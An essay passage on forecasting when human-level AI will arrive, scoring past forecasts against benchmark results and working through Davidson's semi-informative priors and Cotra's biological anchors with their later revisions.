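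One surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was foolish, since about one in 43 unrelated events given a 2.3% chance should happen. The other three results help show whether the forecasts were biased. If the percentages are the chances of a score at least as high as the one achieved, an unbiased forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions. On that reading, the experts' figures for the three benchmarks are a little low but unremarkable, since a quarter of all results should fall in the top quarter of the forecast. It is much harder to attribute the superforecasters' average of 9.7% to bad luck.

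The same people were too optimistic about two other technologies. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 320,000 tonnes that year, and the median expert expected 600,000. The actual amount was 10,000. Those industries must build plants to grow, whereas an AI company can replace its best model several times a year.

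Across all resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But the typical expert or superforecaster did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

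### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the coming year in AI. Most of the 421 participants came through its newsletter and its posts on X. Most of the participants with professional or academic experience in AI had five years or less. Half of all participants expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

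| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
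| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The OSWorld forecast was 60%, which Epoch also called fairly close when it had the result as 66.3%. Epoch later corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the error. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Some participants had ignored the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

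SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the group clearly overestimated progress. Participants forecast that a single model would solve 88% of the problems, more than the 87% that all the models Epoch had run on it had solved between them. They did have good reasons to expect a high score, including the effort that AI companies put into this test.

A new model could change the group's forecasts substantially. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast went from about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement to about 10% above it afterwards.

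Participants could also give 80% intervals, ranges meant to be right 80% of the time. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the true value. That is excellent calibration, although everyone was forecasting the same five numbers.

*AI 2027*, a more ambitious forecast published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario appeared 33 months before the end of 2027. At 65% of the pace, those 33 months of progress would take about 51 months, which moves superintelligence to the middle of 2029. The group expects growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so its adjusted date is the middle of 2030.

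The graders got the 65% pace by averaging across categories of prediction, such as revenue and computing power, because they didn't want one category to dominate. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. If the graders had averaged the individual predictions instead, the pace would have been 75%, or 84% using the median.

The scenario's largest clear miss was also on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. Progress on coding time horizons (the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate) ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the group's forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the graph the group had published, which contained an error. A strict grader would treat the published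 graph as the prediction, for the same reason that Armstrong and his colleagues ignore what forecasters later say they meant.

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and still concluded that events had moved more slowly than the scenario described. But a scenario isn't necessarily its writers' median forecast. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote this one, has given a median of about 2031 for AGI, so he would have expected events to run behind it.

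Less careful enthusiasts did much worse. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public statements, includes a prediction that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%. Elon Musk said in 2025 that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure", which means by the end of 2026.

### Forecasts for 2026

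LEAP's forecasts for 2026 can already be partly checked. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's forecasters about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, more than double the forecast for 2026 and about five years earlier than expected.

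The miss looks smaller when counted in problems because, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the set contained only 15. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. A score of 14% is about two problems, so the experts' forecasts for 2026 and 2030 were only three problems apart. A model as capable as GPT-5.2 could easily solve three or seven of another 15.

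In April and May 2026, LEAP's forecasters predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. To reach the experts' median by the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The question is still open, but this result already exceeds the public's median. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so a few participants may have known the result when they answered.

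The AI Impacts surveys contain dozens of forecasts for particular tasks. These are harder to score because researchers were asked when each task would be feasible, and nobody fixed a test for that in advance. In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast for writing high-school essays was 2026. ChatGPT could write passable ones in late 2022, so that forecast was probably about four years too late. The forecast for driving a truck was 2027, so it isn't due yet. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave at least an even chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Coding agents may already have done this, depending on how much human correction a grader allows.

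*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the most recent overall score, comparing several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Events that the leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months, so progress ran at between a third and all of the pace they predicted. The AI Futures Project's 65% falls within that range.

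Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the result fits his earlier position. He also judged his own forecasts too slow. His ranking of experts above superforecasters matches the XPT's results on AI, which makes it more believable.

### Test scores and wider effects

Prieto's results from 2023 suggested that forecasters underestimate test scores and overestimate the effects of AI on the world. Later results fit this pattern less well, mainly because forecasters underestimated revenue. AI Digest's participants predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of the participants' 80% intervals contained it.

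Some of that error came from an outdated starting point. The survey form listed revenue as $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's figure for August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $21.8 billion from the later figure, still far too low. *AI 2027* came closer, forecasting $18 billion for its leading company, compared with OpenAI's actual revenue of about $20 billion. But it overestimated how fast company value would grow. Its leading company reached $500 billion four months before OpenAI was worth that much in October 2025.

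Forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%. The share rose only to about 0.6%.

Participants also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous action and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Many participants had doubted that a model could give useful help with such weapons to someone with only basic scientific training. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the medians had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. These questions partly tested whether people could predict OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no answer.

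| Exercise | Test scores and time horizons | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament | Too slow | Computing power and papers too fast; economic indicators roughly right |
| XPT | Too slow | Hydrogen and carbon capture too fast |
| AI Digest survey | Two right, two too slow, one too fast | Revenue too slow; public concern too fast |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench too fast; time horizons right or too fast | Revenue slightly too slow; company value too fast |
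| LEAP | LiveCodeBench Pro too slow; time horizon still open | Hiring and data centres not yet due |

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive as quickly as optimists predict, but useful only as quickly as sceptics predict. Epoch thinks the survey largely supports him, with revenue as a possible exception. That exception is large, since revenue is what customers pay. The overestimates mostly concern things that depend on construction or on changes in public opinion. With so few cases, this explanation is only a guess, but it fits the results better than a simple contrast between tests and the economy.

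High test scores can still exaggerate what AI can do. RE-Bench gives a model a well-defined problem with quick feedback, while a researcher at an AI company may have to work with millions of lines of code and several projects at once. None of these benchmarks measures whether software can pursue aims over months, which the 2066 claim requires.

### From one year to forty

The number of questions overstates the amount of evidence. One new model can raise the scores on every benchmark at once, so a forecaster who underestimates progress on one is likely to underestimate it on the others. If *n* results all have a correlation of *c* with one another, their average is only as informative as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent results. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, that is 5/3.8, or about 1.3. The 421 participants in the AI Digest survey don't solve this problem, because they all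 forecast the same year.

The choice of benchmarks also makes large underestimates of progress more likely than large overestimates, even if AI as a whole is progressing as expected. People who write forecasting questions prefer tests on which AI does badly but might soon improve, since questions are dull when AI has already mastered the test or nobody expects its score to change. A score that starts at 2% can't fall much but can rise a long way.

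Even a forecaster with an excellent record over one year may know little about 2066. Two people could both predict next year's benchmark scores by extending the current trend, though one thinks the trend will continue until AI surpasses every expert and the other thinks it will level off in 2035. Their forecasts would be equally accurate for the next nine years. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take several decades, disagree in a similar way. They differ less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much those scores mean.

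In the XPT, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it sooner, but a gap that large would arise by chance 39% of the time. Prieto found that accuracy didn't change with the length of the forecast, but he compared forecasts of less than one year with forecasts of about two.

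The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, their Brier penalties will be 0.98 and 0.83. If he hasn't, they will be 0.0001 and 0.008, and the two groups' scores on the question will barely differ.

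## Calculating a base rate

Every prediction of human-level AI whose date has passed has failed, unless we accept the disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra qualifies. This record alone can't show that today's predictions will fail too, because anyone could have made the same argument against any invention the day before it arrived. Muehlhauser encountered a milder argument, that people have over-hyped AI so often that current projections are probably too optimistic as well. That may be right about some forecasters.

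### What failed predictions can show

Everyone who predicted human-level AI by 1980, 2000 or 2025 was wrong, whether it arrives in 2060 or never. The record of failed predictions fits both outcomes equally well, so we can't use it to tell which to expect. It only rules out arrival dates that have already passed.

If 50 people predicted AI by 1980, they were all wrong because of a single fact, that no such AI existed in 1980. We would learn nothing more about how hard AI is to build from a fifty-first prediction of AI by 1980.

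A record of failed forecasts might tell us something about the forecasters. Suppose ten forecasters each gave a 50% chance to a different, unrelated invention, and none of the inventions arrived. If their estimates were right, the chance of this was only about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰), so we should stop trusting them. But if all ten gave a 50% chance to AI by 1990, they were predicting the same event, and by their own estimate there was a 50% chance that all ten would see no AI by then.

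The failures also come from a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser put 46 of the 65 forecasts in AI Impacts' cleaned list into three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from a series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The best-known failures belong to the first group. Those scientists often expected their early successes on small problems to carry over to large ones, and we should distrust anyone who still reasons that way. But Muehlhauser found that by the mid-1970s most AI researchers had realised how hard the problem was and begun to guard against optimistic forecasts, so if we discount later forecasts because of the early scientists' mistake, we may correct for it twice.

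### Inventions that came late and inventions that haven't come

Many inventions arrived later than people had predicted. A computer became world chess champion 30 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. In 1843 the promoters of the Aerial Transit Company planned to carry passengers by steam-powered aeroplane, but the Wright brothers did not make the first controlled, powered flight until 1903. Flight also came sooner than some people expected. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

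Other inventions that people predicted or attempted still don't exist. The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades, but no commercial power station runs on fusion today. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold, and nobody can yet do it cheaply. Inventors have also failed for centuries to build a perpetual motion machine.

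In 1902 the records of powered flight and perpetual motion both consisted entirely of failures. But the laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion, while birds showed that something heavier than air could fly. Similarly, the human brain shows that a physical system can have general intelligence, though not that people will manage to build one by 2066.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Years of failure to build AI should lower our estimate of its chance of arriving in any given year, though they can't show that it will never arrive. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a way to calculate how far the estimate should fall. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, applies the same reasoning to AGI.

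Treat each year of AI research as a trial that either produces AGI or doesn't, with the same unknown probability of success, *p*, every year. At the start, Laplace's method treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The average of this over all the possible values of *p* is 1/(*n* + 1). In the same way, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *m* years will all fail, given that the first *n* did:

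(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

The chance of success within those *m* years is whatever remains:

*m*/(1 + *n* + *m*)

Researchers usually date the field from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, so by 2026 there have been 70 years without AGI. The chance of AGI within 40 more years is 40/(1 + 70 + 40), or 36%. Within 300 more years it is 300/371, or 81%.

These figures are too high because Laplace's rule starts from an absurd assumption. Before any years have failed, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. Nobody with experience of ambitious research should have believed that in 1956. The early figures also depend on the length of a trial. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Trial length hardly matters now, since monthly trials still give a 36% chance by 2066. But under Laplace's rule,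 the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived in the past 70, even though there were good reasons for doubt before research began.

### Starting with a lower chance

We can build in those doubts by giving more weight to small values of *p*. The simplest way is to pretend that some trials had already failed before 1956. If we add *b* − 1 imaginary failures to the *n* real ones, the chance of success within *m* more years becomes:

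*m*/(*b* + *n* + *m*)

Before any real failures, the chance of success in the first year is 1/(1 + *b*), which Davidson calls the first-trial probability. In Laplace's rule, *b* is 1. If *b* is 299, the first-trial probability is 1/300, the same probability Laplace's rule gives after 298 years of failed work.

| First-trial probability | Chance within 40 years, as of 1956 | Chance by 2066, after 70 failed years | Chance by 2326, after 70 failed years |
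|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 36% | 81% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 19% | 64% |
| 1/300 | 12% | 10% | 45% |
| 1/1000 | 3.8% | 3.6% | 22% |

The 70 failed years greatly reduce Laplace's optimistic initial estimate but barely change an initial estimate of 1/300, because someone who expects a project to take centuries isn't surprised when it fails for 70 years. Davidson concludes that anyone who gives AGI a very low chance in the coming decades must have thought it extremely hard to begin with, or must have other evidence, because the failures since 1956 can't justify such a low figure by themselves. The failures do limit how high the estimate can be. Even if *b* were zero, this formula could give no more than 40/110, or 36%, for 2066.

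The table also undermines a common rule of thumb, that something that has lasted some time will probably last about as long again. Laplace's rule implies this, since it gives a median further wait for AGI of 71 years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the median is 369 years. Davidson's counterexample to the rule of thumb is a building that has stood for a month. We don't expect someone to knock it down next month, because we know that most buildings last much longer.

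The result also depends on how much each failure should lower our estimate of the chance of success. The formula above uses what Davidson calls one "virtual success", an imaginary success counted alongside the imaginary failures. He also considers half a virtual success reasonable. With the same first-trial probability of 1/300, using half makes each failure count for more and lowers the chance of AGI from 10% to about 8% by 2066 and from 45% to about 35% by 2326.

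All these versions assume that AGI must arrive eventually if people keep trying. We can instead assign a probability to AGI being impossible and update it as the years pass. If we start at 20%, the 70 failures raise this probability to only 24% when we use 1/300, but to 95% when we use Laplace's rule. A long run of failures is therefore strong evidence of impossibility only for someone who expected success almost immediately. In the 1/300 case, allowing for impossibility reduces the chance of AGI to about 7% by 2066 and 34% by 2326.

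### How Davidson chose his starting point

Davidson asked what someone should believe about AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI yet. He defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. A collection of specialised programs would count, so his target is easier to reach than a single superhuman person.

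To choose a first-trial probability, he considers four reference classes. He gives the most weight to technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build and that experts consider feasible. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failed projects, his conservative estimate is only a 25% chance of developing AGI in the first 100 years of trying, which implies a first-trial probability of 1/300. His optimistic estimate is a 50% chance in 50 years, or about 1/50.

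The second class is a check on the method. If scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies and each has a high yearly chance of success, several should arrive every few decades, which seems too many. Davidson expected fewer than half a technology, on average, to arrive in ten years, so he set an upper limit of 1/100 on the yearly chance. Lowering the expected number to a quarter gave 1/300.

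The third class consists of developments that transformed work and society. Davidson assumes there have been two and that such developments are more likely in years of faster technological progress. AGI can't be more likely than the whole class, so he gets an upper limit of 1 in 130 for its probability. The last class is notable mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. Davidson thinks this class has the best data but is the least relevant, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

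The chances for 2066 and 2326 below come from putting his first-trial probabilities into the formula.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2066 | AGI by 2326 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible technology a field is trying to build: lower limit | 1/3000 | 1.3% | 9% |
| The same class: conservative estimate | 1/300 | 10% | 45% |
| The same class: optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 25% | 72% |
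| Transformative technologies under development: upper limit | 1/100 | 19% | 64% |
| Developments that transformed society: upper limit | 1/130 | 17% | 60% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 14% | 56% |

Davidson prefers a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He calls all four arguments "fairly weak" and thinks a reasonable person could choose a number three times higher or lower, perhaps more.

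### Counting researchers and computing power

Researchers probably made less progress toward AGI in a year in the 1960s, when few people worked on AI, than they do in a year now. So Davidson also tried counting effort instead of time. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers have done. He uses percentages because research usually has diminishing returns, so a thousand extra years of work matter more to a small field than to a large one.

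If AI research had grown at the same rate as a typical field, counting trials by research growth instead of calendar years should not change the forecast. Davidson takes 4.3% a year as typical, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers between 1930 and 2014. For AI he uses 11%, based on growth in published papers. At that rate, each calendar year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year of typical growth. The 64 years to 2020 therefore count as about 159 trials, and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 count as 40. With *b* still at 299, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, instead of the 4% he gets by counting calendar years.

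The same method can be extended to 2066, but the result depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. Davidson's longer forecasts assume that this number grows 11% a year until 2036 and 4% a year afterwards, which would give AGI about a 13% chance by 2066. If the number stopped growing today, the chance would be about 8% by 2066 and 15% by 2326, whereas counting calendar years would give 45% by 2326. The chance would rise slowly after 2066 because the total amount of work would multiply more slowly. After decades of rapid growth, all past work amounts to only about ten years of work at today's level, so another 40 years at that level would multiply the total by five, but the next 260 would multiply it by only a little over six.

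For computing power, Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. This requires more guesswork, because he has to predict how much companies will spend and estimate how many doublings of computing power are worth one doubling of research. He based that estimate on an OpenAI finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half doublings of efficiency. Total AI research roughly doubled in that period, so he treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power.

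He also tried estimates based on biology, such as the computation a human brain performs by age 30, or that all nervous systems have performed over evolutionary history. He doesn't take any of these literally, and he admits they depart from the spirit of a forecast that ignores how AGI might work.

| Davidson's chance of AGI by 2036 | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
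| Counting calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Counting research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Counting computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave a weight of 30% to each of the three units and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version under which AGI would have been likely before 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low estimates were 1% and 5%, and his high estimates were 18% and 35%.

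Some of that probability was for years that have now passed. If there was no AGI by the end of 2025, his central figure for 2036 falls to 4.6%, which implies that he had given about 3.6% to the years 2021 to 2025. A straight line between his figures for 2036 and 2100 gives 13.6% by 2066. Removing those 3.6 points and rescaling leaves about 10%, the same as the simple formula with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because counting research and computing power raises his estimate, which offsets the reduction from allowing for slower growth after 2036 and the chance that AGI is impossible.

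### What reviewers and readers objected to

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that Davidson models the development of AGI as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, which are repeated attempts with the same probability of success. But research builds on earlier work, so AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. To address this, Davidson tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, while keeping the chance of AGI in the first 100 years the same. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% for two achievements and 6.9% for a hundred, because these models move probability from the earliest years to later ones.

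That reply works only if we don't know how many achievements are still missing. Suppose we knew that three unrelated problems remained unsolved after 70 years of work. Even Laplace's generous rule gives each a 36% chance of being solved by 2066, so the chance of solving all three by then is 0.36³, or less than 5%. In practice the problems would probably be related, and a method that solved one would help with the others, but we can't use the model to calculate how much.

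Another reviewer was uneasy about expressing this kind of uncertainty as a single probability. We might give heads a 50% chance both for a coin we know to be fair and for one whose bias we know nothing about, but a run of ten tails should change our estimate only for the second. Davidson's model captures this difference, because the number of virtual successes controls how much a failure changes the estimate, but the figure "8% by 2036" alone doesn't show how firmly he holds it.

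In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Hanson (2020) contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter key assumptions throughout the text. Davidson's summary lists his main inputs, but some important ones, such as the 4.3% growth rate for a typical field, appear much later.

A LessWrong commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* went further, arguing that it makes no sense to talk about a clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability, and called the method useless. Nothing anyone did in 1956 had a 1 in 300 chance of producing AGI, but we can choose *b* without thinking about the first year. Someone who believes that a field like AI has a 25% chance of reaching its main goal in a century has already chosen a value of about 300, and the first-trial probability is just a convenient way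 to specify the whole curve.

Two comments on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* raise more specific problems. The first points out that the same starting probability should apply to other technologies in the same classes, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality or medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson's upper limit of 1/100 partly addresses this, but he admits that he can't make the check precise. The second suggests counting the people interested in when AI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially, a randomly chosen one probably lives within one doubling time of AI's arrival. If their number grew by 11% a year, AGI would be as likely as not within seven years. That is hard to accept, since the same reasoning would have led to the same conclusion at any earlier point in the growth.

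### The choice of start date

Davidson's table for 2036 shows that the start date can matter a lot. The next table shows how the start date affects the chance of AGI by 2066, counting calendar years.

| When the trials began | First-trial probability 1/2 | 1/100 | 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000: computing power comparable to a brain's becomes affordable | 60% | 24% | 11% |
| 1956: Dartmouth conference | 36% | 19% | 10% |
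| 1945: first digital computer | 33% | 18% | 10% |
| 1650: philosophers try to represent reasoning with symbols | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 5000 BC: people try to automate work | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 5000 BC, weighted by technological progress | 16% | 11% | 7% |

Counting from 5000 BC can make almost any invention look impossible, because for nearly all of those seven thousand years no one had a realistic way to try. Davidson corrects for this by weighting each year by how much technological progress it saw, so early years count for less. The years before 1956 then count as only 139 years, and the chance of AGI by 2066 is between 7% and 16%. Among start dates when digital computers existed, the choice matters only for someone who was very optimistic to begin with.

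### The choice of reference class

No adjustment of this kind solves the main problem, which is deciding what AGI resembles. Davidson's reviewers suggested several other classes, including hard business problems and the time between the first idea for a technology and its realisation. Another was extremely hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, telling the future, cheaply turning lead into gold, and flying to the Moon. Of these, people have achieved only flying to the Moon. Davidson didn't work out what any of the suggested classes would imply.

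The last suggestion shows how easily a forecaster who already has an opinion about AI can find a respectable reference class to support it. The reviewers measured the wait for computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, about a century, and the wait for flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, more than two thousand years. But if we start instead with George Cayley, who sketched an aeroplane with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion in 1799, the wait for flight was also about a century. A median wait of 100 years gives a 19% chance of AGI by 2066, while a median wait of 2,000 years gives about 2%.

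It is safer to use several classes and decide on their weights before calculating the result. Suppose we give equal weight to a class that implies 1/100 and one that implies 1/1000. The first class implies earlier success, so the 70 failures count against it more, and its weight falls from 50% to 39%. Combining the two classes gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2066. But this method replaces one judgement with two, the choice of classes and the choice of weights.

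Davidson also warns that these judgements are too coarse to reflect small changes in what we are forecasting. The claim for 2066 requires one system that outperforms the best experts and has a lasting, human-like character. Fewer scientists are explicitly trying to build such a system than AGI, so the reference class that supports his central figure fits it less well. A 10% base rate for AGI should therefore be an upper limit on the base rate for superhuman digital persons.

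### Whether a base rate is worth having

Every new technology is unprecedented in some respect, so the lack of an exact precedent isn't a good reason to reject base rates for an event like this, as some people do. Forecasters have to start somewhere, and those who don't use a base rate usually start from a vivid story about how AI will develop or a feeling that it sounds too much like science fiction. Davidson's method at least makes forecasters state assumptions that other people can change. Forecasters can also use his numbers to show that an argument doesn't work, such as the claim that 70 years of failure make AGI very unlikely this century.

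The method would deserve more trust if someone had tested it. Davidson left testing for future research, but he suggests listing what people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, applying the method to each item and checking whether the resulting probabilities were well calibrated. This would also show whether some reference classes predict better than others.

A more serious objection is that the method leaves out, by design, how close today's AI is to the goal and how fast it is improving. Davidson accepts that for some people this is the most important evidence. When progress is steady and measurable, as it long was for the number of transistors on a chip, extending the trend is a better method. Suppose someone at the end of 1902 had counted 103 years of failed attempts at powered flight since Cayley's design and started from a first-trial probability of 1/300. The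 formula would have given a 0.25% chance of success in 1903, even though the Wright brothers had made controlled glider flights in the autumn of 1902.

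## Adjusting for trends in computing and AI performance

A base rate doesn't account for how fast AI is improving or how far it still has to go. Forecasters have two main ways to use that evidence to estimate a date. One is to estimate how much computation it would take to train human-level AI and when a developer could afford it. The other is to measure how the length of tasks AI can complete has grown, and extend that trend.

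### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, then one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts. Her target was "transformative AI". Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* defines this as AI powerful enough to bring us into "a new, qualitatively different future", for example by automating scientific research. Her method takes living brains as a guide to how much computation such an AI would need. It has five steps:

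1. Estimate how many operations per second a human brain performs.
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train a model of that size.
3. Project how quickly computation gets cheaper, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the amount needed.
4. Project how much a developer will spend on training one model.
5. For each year, work out how much training a developer could afford, and the probability that it would be enough.

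Suppose, for illustration, that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a model of that size has to learn from 10¹⁴ examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10²⁹ operations. If the model has to act for an hour before anyone can tell how well it did, training takes 3,600 times as many, or 3.6 × 10³². If that takes a year, training takes about 3 × 10³⁶ operations.

Suppose a developer in 2020 could afford 10²⁶ operations. By 2040, a dollar buys 250 times as much computation, better algorithms make that computation 190 times as useful, and developers spend 100 times as much. The developer can then afford the equivalent of about 5 × 10³² operations, enough for the one-second and one-hour cases but not the one-year case. A forecaster who gives the three cases 20%, 40% and 40% would therefore assign a 60% chance to such an AI by 2040.

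Cotra used ranges instead of single numbers for the training requirement. The possibilities she considered ran from the computation one brain performs as a person grows up to the total performed by all animal brains over evolutionary history. Her median date was about 2050.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Progress had surprised her, and she had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough. She also admitted that her original probabilities "bounced around quite a lot" from day to day.

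In 2021, Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, relying partly on Cotra's first report. Interpolating linearly between the last two figures gives a little over 50% by the end of 2066. His forecast and Cotra's are now mainly of historical interest because later data have changed one of the most important inputs.

### Why the 2050 date was probably too late

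Cotra's method depends on the growth of effective computing, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander reports that she expected effective computing to grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's data, it grew 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2025. She was nearly right about how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, but she expected algorithms to become only 30% more efficient each year, and they became about 200% more efficient.

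Cotra based her figure mainly on the image-recognition result that Davidson used, which implies an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She lowered this rate because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but could not yet do so with transformative AI. She wrote that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious gains.

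GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. The next table shows how long effective computing would take to grow a trillionfold, to 10³⁵ operations.

| Improvement in algorithms each year | Growth in effective computing each year | Time to grow a trillionfold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra) | 3.6-fold | 21.6 years | 2042 |
| 1.7-fold (the image-recognition result) | 4.7-fold | 18 years | 2038 |
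| 3-fold (Epoch) | 10.7-fold | 11.7 years | 2032 |

The last row also includes somewhat faster growth in computation. Cotra's own median was later than the first row because she gave some weight to much larger requirements. In 2025 a reviewer, John Crox, put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's later version of the model, which accounts for AI speeding up AI research. This moved the median from 2043 to 2030.

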